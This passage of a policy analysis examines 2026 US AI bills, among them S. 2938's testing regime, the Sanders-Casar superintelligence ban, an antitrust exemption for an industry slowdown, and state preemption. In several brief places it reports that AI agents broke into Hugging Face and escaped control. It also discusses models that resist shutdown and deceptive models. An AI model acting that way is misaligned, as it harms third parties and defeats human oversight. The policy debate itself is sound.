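By 2026 the free-market critics were talking more about lost inventions. Reason quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who argues that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, exists because researchers could freely release imperfect models and improve them. He was criticizing the AI LEAD Act's strict liability, which has no compute threshold to protect small laboratories. But AlphaFold came from Google DeepMind, so while the example is evidence that liability might slow research, it provides almost no evidence about whether liability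 would protect Google from competitors.

The entrenchment argument applies less to S. 2938 than to the license Hawley proposed in 2023. The bill charges developers no fee, and the government's own testers would do most of the work, though developers would still have to pay lawyers and spend staff time answering requests. Delay could be the largest burden. If the department held up a release for three months, Google could still sell its other products, but a start-up with only one model might run out of money.

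### The threshold and the fine

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations protects most small developers from even these costs. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, a training run at the threshold would cost $100 million. A company that can raise that much for one run can probably also afford to cooperate with the Energy Department.

This protection would weaken as computing became cheaper, because smaller developers would cross the threshold. If the price halved every two years, the same run would cost $25 million after four years and about $9 million after seven, when the program ended. Meanwhile, better algorithms would let some dangerous models fall below the threshold.

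The threshold also doesn't help a small company that builds on another company's large model. The bill applies its duties to anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, but does not define "substantially". Five people who spent $20,000 retraining a published frontier model to read medical scans might have the same duties as the company that spent $100 million creating it.

The minimum fine of $1 million a day would be ruinous for small start-ups. One with annual revenue of $10 million would owe more than a year's revenue by the eleventh day. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, so a full year of minimum fines, $365 million, would cost it less than 1 percent of that.

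A developer that complies pays no fine, so the fine alone doesn't entrench anyone. But a small company without lawyers is more likely to misread the word "substantially", and the risk of being wrong may keep it from trying. The minimum fine also gives a large company only a weak reason to comply. If delaying a new model would cost it $5 million a day in sales, paying the minimum would be cheaper than waiting, though a court could choose to impose a larger fine.

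A fine based on revenue would be more sensible for both kinds of company. Five percent of annual revenue would be $2.35 billion for Anthropic and $500,000 for the start-up. The sponsors could set a minimum fine for developers with no revenue, so that a rich laboratory that sells nothing would still be penalized for breaking the law.

### Open models and the LLaMA letter

The entrenchment argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run and modify. Hawley and Blumenthal considered this problem before they wrote S. 2938. On June 6, 2023, they sent Mark Zuckerberg a letter about LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released to approved researchers that February. Within days of that release, someone had put the full model on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could download it.

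The letter, published by Senator Josh Hawley's office (2023), is more balanced than its critics suggested. The senators accepted that open models help researchers find and fix flaws, and they warned that centralizing AI could "further entrench incumbent tech firms". But they concluded that, "at least at this stage", a company could control a centralized model better than an open one because it could update the model when people abused it. A developer can't take back copies of a model it has already published.

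To show the difference between ChatGPT and LLaMA, the senators described asking each model to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and begging for money. ChatGPT refused, but LLaMA wrote the note. The senators asked Zuckerberg nine questions, including what risk assessment Meta had done and whether it had considered letting researchers use LLaMA without giving them the whole model.

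Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that LLaMA's release did not pose an unacceptable risk because the model was smaller and less capable than the best closed ones. He preferred to regulate how people use models. He and Falcon also pointed out that an institute backed by the UAE government had released a better open model that the Senate could do nothing about. This is a good objection to singling out LLaMA, but it is less persuasive for a frontier model, since there may be no equally capable foreign one to download.

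The letter is weak evidence that the senators were protecting Big Tech, because it criticized Meta, itself a Big Tech company. Steven Weber, a Berkeley professor, suspected Microsoft of acting through OpenAI to suppress a competitor, as it had once tried to suppress the free operating system Linux. Even if he was right about Microsoft, the senators had attacked one large company in a way that could benefit another, which is different from protecting them all.

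S. 2938 is less strict on open models than the letter might suggest. LLaMA would fall far below its threshold, and the developer of a larger model could still publish the weights after joining the testing program and handing over what the energy secretary requested. But publication counts as deployment, and the rule about modification makes openness more burdensome. If 200 companies use a closed model through its developer's website, normally only the developer has duties under the bill. If they instead download an open model and substantially retrain it, there could be 201 developers with duties. The department might be unable to enforce the bill against a first developer in China, but it could enforce it against an American start-up that built on that developer's model.

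Congress could fix most of this by exempting small companies that retrain a model the department has already tested, unless they add a dangerous ability or remove a safeguard. Removing a safeguard by accident would have to count too, or some of the models most worth testing would go untested.

The senators' confidence in centralized control also looks less justified than it did in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, even though OpenAI kept its models closed and could monitor and change them. Keeping a model closed makes it harder for outsiders to misuse, but it doesn't guarantee that the company can control it.

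### Does S. 2938 let the government nationalize AI?

S. 2938 would require the Energy Department's testing program to "develop proposed options" for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seems likely to arise. Congress would have to pass another law to carry out such a proposal. Reason is therefore wrong to claim that the department "would be allowed to nationalize the technology" if it thought adverse incidents likely enough.

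A president who seized an AI company relying on S. 2938 would probably lose in court. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because no law had authorized the seizure.

MIRI's commentary more accurately describes nationalization as "on the table", and praises the clause for showing that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously. Someone who fears nationalization can dislike the clause because governments tend to use existing plans in an emergency, and taking over AI companies would be easier if the Energy Department had already written a plan for it.

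A better reason to worry about S. 2938 is that the department could end up with working copies of the most capable American models. The bill has no rule about what else the government may do with the weights the secretary collects, which agencies may run the model or when the department must delete its copy. An intelligence agency might be tempted to use the Energy Department's copy of a model that the developer had refused to sell it. The developer could sue, but it might never find out. A clause that limited the weights to testing and required a record of everyone who used them would remove much of this danger without weakening the tests.

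A bill that Sanders proposed in June 2026 comes much closer to nationalization, because it would transfer half of each AI company's stock to the public. Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that it would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could vote the shares to block decisions that it thought would hurt Americans. The bill would also make companies separate their AI businesses from their other businesses, which is the most ambitious antimonopoly measure in any of the senators' AI bills.

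Thierer calls the proposal "the most hideous form of crony capitalism" in Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1000 a Month* (2026). The article adds that it could cover companies such as Tesla and Dell, which are very different from OpenAI. His language is overheated, since taking half of a company hardly favors it. But he has a point about the incentives the proposal would create. Once households received money from the AI companies' profits, voters would have a reason to oppose anything that reduced those profits, including competition from new firms and expensive safety rules. The government would also rely partly on the earnings of an industry it regulates.

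### The Sanders-Casar ban

Three months later Sanders proposed to stop much of that industry's work. He and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". This description combines the antimonopolists' opposition to oligarchs with safety concerns about uncontrollable machines.

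Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence during those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their first summary, included AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range" of domains. The introduced bill required AI to exceed human abilities across *most* domains, so matching them would no longer be enough, according to the sponsors' release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, however it performs on other tasks.

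The ban is still broader than the definition in S. 2938, which also requires that a system can act autonomously and could modify itself. Sanders and Casar would ban a model that outperformed people at most intellectual tasks, even if it only answered questions and could not modify itself. That model would not be superintelligent under S. 2938 unless someone could easily add the missing abilities.

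Crowell & Moring describes the Sanders-Casar definition of superintelligence differently, saying it includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep operating when a person tries to shut the model down. These look more like the dangerous capabilities that the bill tells the new agency to monitor and remove. The difference matters a lot to companies because OpenAI's agents had already broken into secured systems that summer. If that ability alone made a model superintelligent, the bill would ban models that already exist.

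The bill would also immediately pause the development of advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that advanced AI here means systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

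It would be a cabinet department with scientific advisers. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

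Under S. 2938, an energy secretary who did the minimum would leave developers nearly free. But under the Sanders-Casar bill, a president who disliked the law could do more damage to the industry by neglecting it than by enforcing it, because the pause would continue indefinitely if the new department were never staffed. That design makes sense if advanced AI is as dangerous as the sponsors think, since pausing too long would then be safer than resuming too soon. But "fully staffed" is a poor test for ending a pause, because government departments nearly always have vacancies.

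The pause could also entrench the largest companies. If it stopped development but not sales, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep selling their current models while nobody else could legally train a competitor. At the invented price of a dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, the bill would apply to a $10 million training run, which many start-ups can afford. When the pause ended, the companies with the most money and lawyers would probably be the first to get charters. Sanders could reduce this effect by setting a deadline for charter decisions and reserving some of the first charters for new firms. Opponents of superintelligence might still accept three entrenched companies if they believed the alternative was extinction.

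Some AI workers support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". It also reports that the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democratic majorities will improve its chances of a hearing, but Trump can still veto it.

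### Presidents and chief executives

Several bills would give officials direct power over AI companies. The entries for the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are based on Crowell & Moring's descriptions.

| Proposal | Who would have the power | What they could do | Which companies or situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Energy secretary | Demand code, training data and weights | Models above 10²⁶ operations |
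| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | Order a shutdown | Certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Grant or refuse charters; supervise destruction of superintelligence | Models of 10²⁵ operations or more |
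| Sanders's stock bill | Seven-member commission | Block company decisions with the public's shares | Revenue of at least $200 million |

Hawley fears that AI companies will become "governments unto themselves". But the federal government already has an army, prisons and the power to tax, and control over which companies could develop AI would add to its power. A president with that control could punish a company that criticized him without accusing it of anything. The department might take two years to consider the critic's application for a charter and approve a loyal rival's in a month. The rival would then owe its position to the president, and both would gain power.

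If Congress passed the bills soon, President Trump's appointees would have these powers until January 2029. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that Trump has announced plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar. Democrats who want a strong agency should ask whether they would still want it under Trump, and Republicans who want one should ask the same about a President Sanders.

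Private power is also dangerous, and in some ways it is harder to challenge than state power. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI should run hacking tests with weakened safeguards. If an agency unfairly refuses a charter, the developer can appeal to a court, and Congress can cut the agency's budget. People outside a company have no comparable way to challenge, before harm happens, its decision to continue a dangerous experiment. Customers can switch to a competitor, but they may not know about the experiment, and the people it harms may not be customers.

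How to balance these fears depends partly on how powerful AI will become. If it remains a useful but ordinary technology, giving a president the power to stop its development is hard to justify, and liability and competition law can deal with most of the harm. If superintelligence is possible within a few years, whoever controls it could have more power than any company or government has now. Nationalization would then only move that power to the government. A ban would keep anyone from having it, but only if it applied to the government too. Sanders and Casar's bill would forbid any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence. Courts often presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, so the bill should name federal agencies. Otherwise, the Defense Department might argue that the ban does not apply to it.

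For dangers short of superintelligence, an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act seems better than a permanent system of charters. A secretary would need evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk to use it, whereas a department that issues charters would have constant power over every developer. Any emergency order should expire after a few weeks unless a judge extends it. A president could still abuse this power, but he would have to issue the order publicly and defend it in court.

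## The dispute over an antitrust exemption for AI companies

AI companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, without an order from any official. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the leading developers to do this and asked the government to relax antitrust law where it blocked such an agreement. Hawley rejected the exemption on September 30, at his hearing on rogue agents. According to MeriTalk, he also refused to let the companies write the regulations or to have "them colluding any further".

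On most of the bills, a senator can favor both stricter safety rules and weaker AI companies. On the proposed antitrust exemption, a senator has to choose between these goals, because the exemption would promote safety by letting the largest companies cooperate.

### Who asked for what

Pressure for a slowdown had been building since June, when Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

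In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to get authoritarian ones to join. He wanted to give companies enough time to make their models safe and evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training.

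Only the agreement among companies raises an antitrust problem. It might limit the computation used in training, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A waiver for conversations would not clearly allow companies to adopt the limits they discuss.

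Other chief executives were vaguer. Altman agreed with the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk backed Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested companies could hold back releases instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to discuss it.

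Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Hawley's complaint fits that request better than it fits OpenAI's public statements.

The request doesn't seem to have made it into a bill. Neither Reuters nor Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) mentions an exemption in describing the draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the pacing ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. The commentator thezvi reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

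### Three laboratories and a six-month limit

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the law only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

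Suppose three laboratories sell most of the world's frontier AI, and their chief executives sign a pact not to start any training run above 10²⁷ operations (an invented limit) from January 1 to June 30. Outside evaluators will check that they comply. All three laboratories sincerely want time for safety research. A business customer that had expected a better model in March sues them.

If the court sees the pact as a bare limit on output, the customer doesn't have to prove that it harmed competition, and the laboratories can't defend it by proving that it made anyone safer. If the court instead applies the rule of reason, the customer would have to show harm, probably by pointing to the delayed models and the laboratories' market share. The laboratories would then have to show that the pact had some benefit to competition. Even then, the customer could argue that the laboratories should have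 shared test results and let each one set its own schedule.

The wording and structure of an agreement therefore matter a lot. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timeline. They also describe an intermediate arrangement in which a developer whose model can exploit software flaws by itself cannot go further until the model passes certain safety tests. This would probably have a better chance in court than a fixed six-month limit, because a laboratory whose model passed quickly could carry on.

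The Supreme Court also disregarded the reason for an agreement in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where the society's code of ethics barred engineers from competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would tempt engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defense because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful, which was an argument to make to Congress. The Court noted that badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts are also dangerous, and that judges couldn't protect the public by giving the manufacturers monopoly privileges.

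The laboratories' lawyers could rightly point out that the engineers had suppressed competition on price, while the pact would leave each laboratory free to undercut the others. But their main defense would still be that competition makes companies careless, and the engineers made that argument and lost. Holland & Knight thinks that even a compelling safety reason is unlikely to save an agreement that a court considers a bare limit on output. A customer who sued and won could collect three times its losses.

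### What current law allows

Antitrust law allows any AI lab to slow down on its own, and it allows labs to warn each other about many dangers. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, provided that companies did not share prices, output or business plans. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could presumably tell Anthropic how its agents escaped.

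The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research limited protection. Courts must judge such ventures under the rule of reason, and participants that notify the government owe only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit. Three laboratories could use the Act to build a shared test for deceptive models. It would help much less with the pact, because a promise not to train a model is hard to describe as joint research.

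A company can also submit a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department was also considering new guidance. A favorable letter states only the department's own intentions, so a state attorney general or a customer could still sue, although a court might find the letter persuasive.

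### The argument for an exemption

The companies' case has roughly this form:

- Slower development would give safety research time to catch up.
- A company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that carry on.
- Companies must therefore agree to slow down together.
- Antitrust law deters them from agreeing.
- The government should therefore exempt the agreement.

Amodei defends the first step by comparing today's models with those of 2023, which he thinks were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Current models are capable enough to study, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. That reduction depends on companies using the time for safety, which an exemption alone wouldn't require.

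The second step is the prisoner's dilemma in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Every company might prefer that they all slow down, but each does better by racing whatever the others do. This claim has been weaker since November 30, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic could afford the delay because it had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, but few companies would wait a year on those terms.

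The dilemma is also an awkward argument for an exemption, because allowing companies to make an agreement doesn't remove the temptation to cheat on it. If one laboratory secretly kept training while the other two waited, it would gain more than in an open race. Evaluators might catch it, but somebody would still have to impose a penalty. A fourth company that never signed the agreement could keep training without violating it.

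The third step is the weakest. If a law slows all the companies, they don't have to agree with each other to slow down, and obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. They can also lobby for that law together, since the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not prohibit joint appeals to the government.

The antitrust risk of the pact would alarm any competent lawyer. The claim that antitrust law deters cooperation is less convincing for ordinary safety work, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already talking. However, Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial collaboration. If so, clearer rules would remove much of the problem. An article in Lawfare suggests that the antitrust agencies announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the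 rule of reason, which they could do without new legislation.

### Cartels and private rulemaking

A cartel that did not care about safety might want the same pact. If each of the three laboratories had planned to spend $4 billion on training in those six months, and the pact let each save half, they would save $6 billion in total. They could also keep selling their old models with less fear that one of the others would release a better one. A court or regulator would struggle to tell whether the laboratories had made the pact for safety or for profit.

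Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chairman of the FTC, said the companies were asking for new regulation that would protect them from challengers, and that asking for an antitrust exemption as well should make everyone "deeply suspicious". *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, similarly argues that the plan would benefit Anthropic at the expense of newer companies.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he questions whether the industry should police itself. He also notes that Anthropic is currently ahead of its competitors. A limit on training would tend to preserve that lead.

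Smaller developers also object to who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, wrote that a small group of "commercially aligned companies" could not be allowed to write them under an antitrust waiver. Amodei has conceded part of this, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

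### Hawley's allies and their reasons

Hawley's position follows from his earlier views. In February 2025 he told Gail Slater, then nominated to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, that he was "extremely concerned" about monopoly power in AI, according to his office. In 2026 his refusal put him on the same side as Ferguson and two of the best-known antimonopolists of the Biden administration. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous products and contained no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who had run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law already permits legitimate safety work.

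They agree on much less than this suggests. Ferguson distrusts the regulation almost as much as the exemption, while Hawley wants compulsory testing. Khan relies on current law, which Hawley thinks needs new liability rules.

PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that other lawmakers have also resisted a waiver, but it does not name them. Warren's campaign to break up technology companies and Klobuchar's antitrust bill suggest that both senators would be hard to persuade. Klobuchar and Blumenthal have also worked on bills that would impose legal requirements on developers. A senator who prefers that approach can oppose the exemption and still accept the reason for it.

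Hawley's alternative is liability. He promised that his bill with Murphy would give companies "every incentive to keep their products safe", according to MeriTalk. Unlike a voluntary pause, liability applies to every American developer at once, so it doesn't put the careful ones at a disadvantage. Amodei accepts that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care but denies that this is enough, and he is right about the largest harms.

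### A lone pause, a supervised exemption or a public rule

| | Pause by one company | Narrow supervised exemption | Public rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who slows down | That company | Companies that sign | Every company the law covers |
| Who sets the limit | The company | The companies, with official approval | Congress or an agency |
| Penalty for breaking it | None, apart from embarrassment | Whatever the agreement provides | Fines or a court order |
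| Antitrust risk | None | Low, within the approved terms | None for obeying it |

A pause by one company is the quickest kind to arrange and requires nobody's permission. Rivals can also learn from it what a company loses by delaying. But the company can end the pause whenever its investors lose patience.

The Defense Production Act offers a precedent for a supervised exemption. It gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they join certain voluntary agreements under government supervision. Federal officials used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment. A version for AI companies could require an official at every meeting and publication of the terms, ban any talk of prices or customers, and expire after six months. These conditions would make a cartel harder to hide, but they would depend on officials who wanted the slowdown to work.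 Reuters reported that Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces".

A public rule avoids most of the objections to a cartel, although companies would still lobby over its contents. By the end of November, Amodei himself had turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five principles, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But legislation is slow compared with AI development, which is why he had argued in September that companies should set standards together while they waited for Congress, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That is a good reason to share test results now, which the law already allows, but a weaker reason to let three companies decide how fast the whole industry moves.

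Hawley was therefore right to refuse a broad exemption, but none of his bills would limit how fast companies build models, which is the exemption's purpose. S. 2938 would require models to be tested, and his liability bills would make building them quickly more expensive. He and Blumenthal could amend S. 2938 to allow a temporary ceiling on training runs for every covered developer, subject to court review. The three laboratories would then get their six months without having to sign an agreement.

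## State AI laws and the fight over federal preemption

If Congress sets binding rules for AI developers, it will also have to decide what happens to existing state rules. State lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA and other industry groups want a single national standard instead.

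Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can preempt state laws by saying so in a statute. Even without an explicit clause, a court will set aside a state law if nobody could obey both it and federal law.

The effect of a preemption clause depends on whether the federal rule is a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which stops them from going further. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states set a higher one. A politician who calls for "a national standard" could mean a floor or a ceiling.

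### A floor and a ceiling in Utah

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, wrote HB 286. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have applied to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in S. 2938. The heaviest duties were for developers earning at least $500 million a year, which would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. A developer whose chatbot had a million monthly users and could foreseeably reach minors would also have needed a plan to protect children. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

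The bill failed in 2026, but Fiefia plans to bring it back. Suppose Utah passes it and Congress then sets two hypothetical requirements for the same developers, to report incidents within 30 days and to hire an outside auditor every year. If the federal law were a floor, a developer would have to report to Utah within 15 days and also hire the auditor. If it were a ceiling, the developer would still need the auditor, but Utah couldn't enforce its 15-day deadline, even if its officials thought 30 days was too long to wait for news of an escaped AI agent.

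Real laws are harder to rank by strictness. Utah might require a more detailed safety plan than Congress does but exempt some incidents that Congress wants reported, so neither law would be stricter overall. A court could compare the laws duty by duty and apply the stricter rule each time, or compare them as a whole and let only one stand. The first method makes more sense, but a federal bill that sets a floor should specify it.

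### The vote of 99 to 1

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. The moratorium included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

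That tally understates support for preemption. Senators were voting on one version of it, a ten-year moratorium that offered nothing in return. A senator who wanted a shorter ban, or federal rules first, had good reason to vote for removal. So did a senator who liked the moratorium but saw that it would lose, since voting to save it would have annoyed constituents and achieved nothing.

Because only one senator voted to keep the moratorium, nearly every senator who has supported preemption since then must have voted to remove it. Thune and Cruz spent part of September 2026 negotiating a bill that would displace some state laws, yet at least one of them must have voted to remove the moratorium. The vote is strong evidence that senators rejected a long ban with no federal replacement, but weak evidence that they want states to keep regulating AI.

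### From the defense bill to an executive order

Republicans tried again within five months, and by November 19, 2025, they were circulating new language to preempt the enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill failed.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband program money meant for purposes other than building networks.

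A president can't preempt state law alone. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued this within days of the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force can ask a court to strike down a state law, but it has to show that the law violates the Constitution or a federal statute. Withholding money is more direct, though a state might decide to keep its AI law and give up the grant.

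On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

The administration has had more success pressuring state legislators than making legal arguments. In February 2026 a White House office told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Republican voters don't seem to have held the dispute against Fiefia, who unseated a Republican state senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

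In Colorado, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". How much the lawsuits contributed to the change is unclear, since Colorado might have weakened the law anyway. But a state that expects years of litigation against the federal government has a reason to accept a weaker law, even if it would probably win.

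### Why both camps defended state laws

Antimonopoly politicians and AI safety advocates shared a reason to oppose the moratorium. Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so blocking state regulation would have left AI developers mostly unregulated.

Antimonopolists also have a reason to oppose preemption even if the federal law is good. A company has to persuade one committee chair in Washington to weaken a single national rule, but it may have to persuade fifty legislatures to weaken state laws. State attorneys general are a further check because a president can't dismiss them. Hawley and Blumenthal have both been state attorneys general. Neither their data bill nor Hawley and Durbin's AI LEAD Act would override stronger state protections.

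People worried about AI safety put more weight on speed. At a debate on December 1, 2026, Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also called the states "laboratories of democracy" that give Congress examples to build on. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, will join the House in January. Crowell & Moring reports that he wants federal safety standards, independent verification and protection for whistleblowers.

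But safety advocates have less reason than antimonopolists to defend state laws permanently. If a developer in a state with no rules loses control of an AI agent, the agent can hack a hospital in Utah, whatever Utah's law requires. States also can't easily run classified tests or negotiate with China. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states.

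A safety advocate could therefore accept a federal ceiling on state rules if the federal rules were strict and Congress kept them up to date. An antimonopolist would probably be harder to satisfy, because having many regulators itself protects against a company capturing one of them.

### Do many state laws hurt small firms most?

Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, said in the same debate that inconsistent state requirements could be particularly expensive for smaller businesses, and that some services might withdraw from the most difficult states. This applies the entrenchment argument to state laws, and antimonopolists ought to take it seriously. If complying with each state's AI law cost $40,000 (an invented figure), complying in all fifty states would cost $2 million. That would be negligible for Google, but a start-up with revenue of $5 million would spend 40 percent of it on compliance.

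The argument doesn't work for a law like HB 286. A start-up that has never trained a model above 10²⁶ operations would have no duties under it, and would still have none if all fifty states passed their own versions. Only a handful of very large developers would have extra paperwork.

Schruers has a stronger case against laws on ordinary uses of technology. He pointed out that some rules require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it. A small company with a chatbot for teenagers could easily be subject to both. States may also define AI products differently, so the company would need a lawyer to find out which laws apply.

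However, the leading House bill would do little about those laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026, covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its original preemption clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors and enforce their general laws. OpenAI would have fewer state rules to follow, but the small chatbot company would still face the rules of all fifty states, so the benefits of preemption for small firms are a poor reason to support this clause.

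In CCIA's best-known estimate, from November 2025, its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Around $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate measures gains to the Treasury, so it doesn't show how much a start-up would save on legal fees.

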